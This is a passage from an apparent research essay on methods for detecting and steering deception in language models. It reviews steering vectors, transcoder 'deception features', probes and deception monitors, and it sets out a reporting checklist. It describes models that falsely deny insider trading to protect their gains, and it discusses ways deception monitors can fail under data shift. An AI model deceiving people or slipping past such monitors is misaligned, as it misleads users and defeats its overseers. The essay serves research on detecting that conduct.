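The steering result supports the claim that this vector, at this strength, makes the model give more false answers to the tested prompts. But the vector might simply make the model say false things, whether or not they would mislead anyone. *Rift* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a direction that separated lies from honest answers (AUC 0.93) removed the correct word from the answers in all eight tests. This looked like lying, but the answers were incoherent and read like fiction, with "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". Subtracting the direction from deceptive runs never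 made the answers truthful.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) suggests a test for whether the benefit of misleading someone affects the model's preference. A model plays a stock trader who may have traded on inside information, and is later asked about it. Falsely denying the trade protects the model's gains, while falsely confessing to one gains it nothing. A vector for deception should therefore increase false denials more than false confessions.

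This comparison alone can't rule out a simpler explanation, that the vector just makes the model say "no" more often. Adding a version in which traders receive a bonus would address this, because the profitable lie would then be a false "yes". If steering increases the profitable lie in both versions, neither general inaccuracy nor a preference for "no" can explain the result.

Steering in both directions can also show that a set of features doesn't simply increase a behavior when amplified and reduce it when suppressed. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) identifies 112 "deception features" in Qwen 3-4b and steers with the ten most common. Negative steering made every deceptive response non-deceptive. Positive steering made 21% of the non-deceptive responses deceptive, but it also made 50% of the deceptive ones non-deceptive. Disruption may therefore explain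 part of negative steering's success, but probably not all of it, since negative steering made deceptive responses non-deceptive twice as often as positive steering did.

Even if the invented report's three numbers passed these tests, they would not fully support its headline. "The model's" implies that the model uses this latent when it deceives without steering. To test that, the researchers should ablate the latent on prompts where the model already deceives and compare the result with ablating other latents that are equally active. A larger drop in deception from ablating this latent would be good evidence that the model uses it, while no drop could mean that another part of the model compensated. The word "the" also implies that there is only one such feature, which seems unlikely given the 112 candidates in Qwen.

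Shkolnikov adds that a deceptive mechanism does not show that the model came up with the deception. Someone who reads a misleading script aloud may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from the script. A model's strategy can likewise come from a prompt or the training data.

### Is usefulness enough?

A company that wants to flag deceptive answers may not need most of this audit. Its monitor has to catch enough deception without raising too many false alarms in the conversations where it will be used. The company can estimate both rates from a labelled sample of those conversations. Even a probe that detects role-play could be a good monitor if, in that setting, the model deceives people only while playing a role. A steering tool needs reliable effects and tolerable side effects. If the company required either tool to be faithful to the model's computation, it could reject one that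 works.

Joshi and colleagues discuss a group of researchers who defend this pragmatic approach. These researchers choose tasks where success would bring them closer to a practical goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks instead of by scores such as reconstruction error. Joshi and colleagues praise the wording of a study of probes for monitoring Google's Gemini, because its claims are about how well the probes perform, not what the model represents.

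Usefulness can also be evidence for an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) counts it as a form of fruitfulness, which is how well an explanation fits data that were not available when researchers devised it. The paper treats fruitfulness as one virtue alongside accuracy, simplicity and internal consistency.

The main objection is that deployment data change. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a refusal feature found in chat-formatted data that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal mechanisms that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. For example, a probe for role-play and a probe for deception could have the same AUROC on role-played lies, but only the deception probe would catch a model that lies outside role-play.

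This is a strong argument against assuming that a monitor will keep working, but it doesn't show that faithfulness tests would solve the problem. A circuit that passes a faithfulness test on one set of prompts can also fail on another. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict in advance which changes in the data will cause failures. For many monitors, testing on more varied data probably takes less effort than faithfulness tests as a way to find weaknesses.

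More varied data cannot help with conditions that nobody can sample, such as a kind of deception that no model has yet shown. A prediction about those conditions has to rest on an explanation of why the model acts as it does, and a monitor's past success gives little evidence about which explanation is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to two research groups that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although both explanations appeared valid. That conflict matters only to someone who wants to know how the model computes its answers.

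Evidence that a monitor works under the tested conditions is enough to claim that it is useful under those conditions. A developer can report that a monitor caught 95% of the deceptive answers in last month's conversations without explaining the mechanism. But a developer who concludes that the model is not trying to deceive us because the monitor flagged nothing does need to explain the mechanism.

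### What to report

Barez et al. and Joshi et al. propose longer checklists, but four items would have prevented most of the problems in the invented report.

1. **The claim**, worded no more strongly than the evidence allows. "A linear probe separates role-played lies from honest answers at this layer" is a claim that the AUROC of 0.98 can support.
2. **The measurement**, including the unit or direction, the score, the test data and how common positive cases were. For an intervention, this also means the strength, the token positions and any replacement value.
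3. **The baseline**, which should match the claim: random vectors for steering, equally active latents for ablation, and a classifier that sees only the text for a probe. A tool also needs a comparison with the simplest alternative, such as a prompt.
4. **The variation across procedures**, such as different seeds, samples of text, paraphrases and settings. Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. If three ways of choosing which tokens to probe gave AUROCs of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.71, the sensitivity would be 0.27/0.88, or 0.31. Because this range tends to grow as researchers try more settings, they should report all the individual results too.
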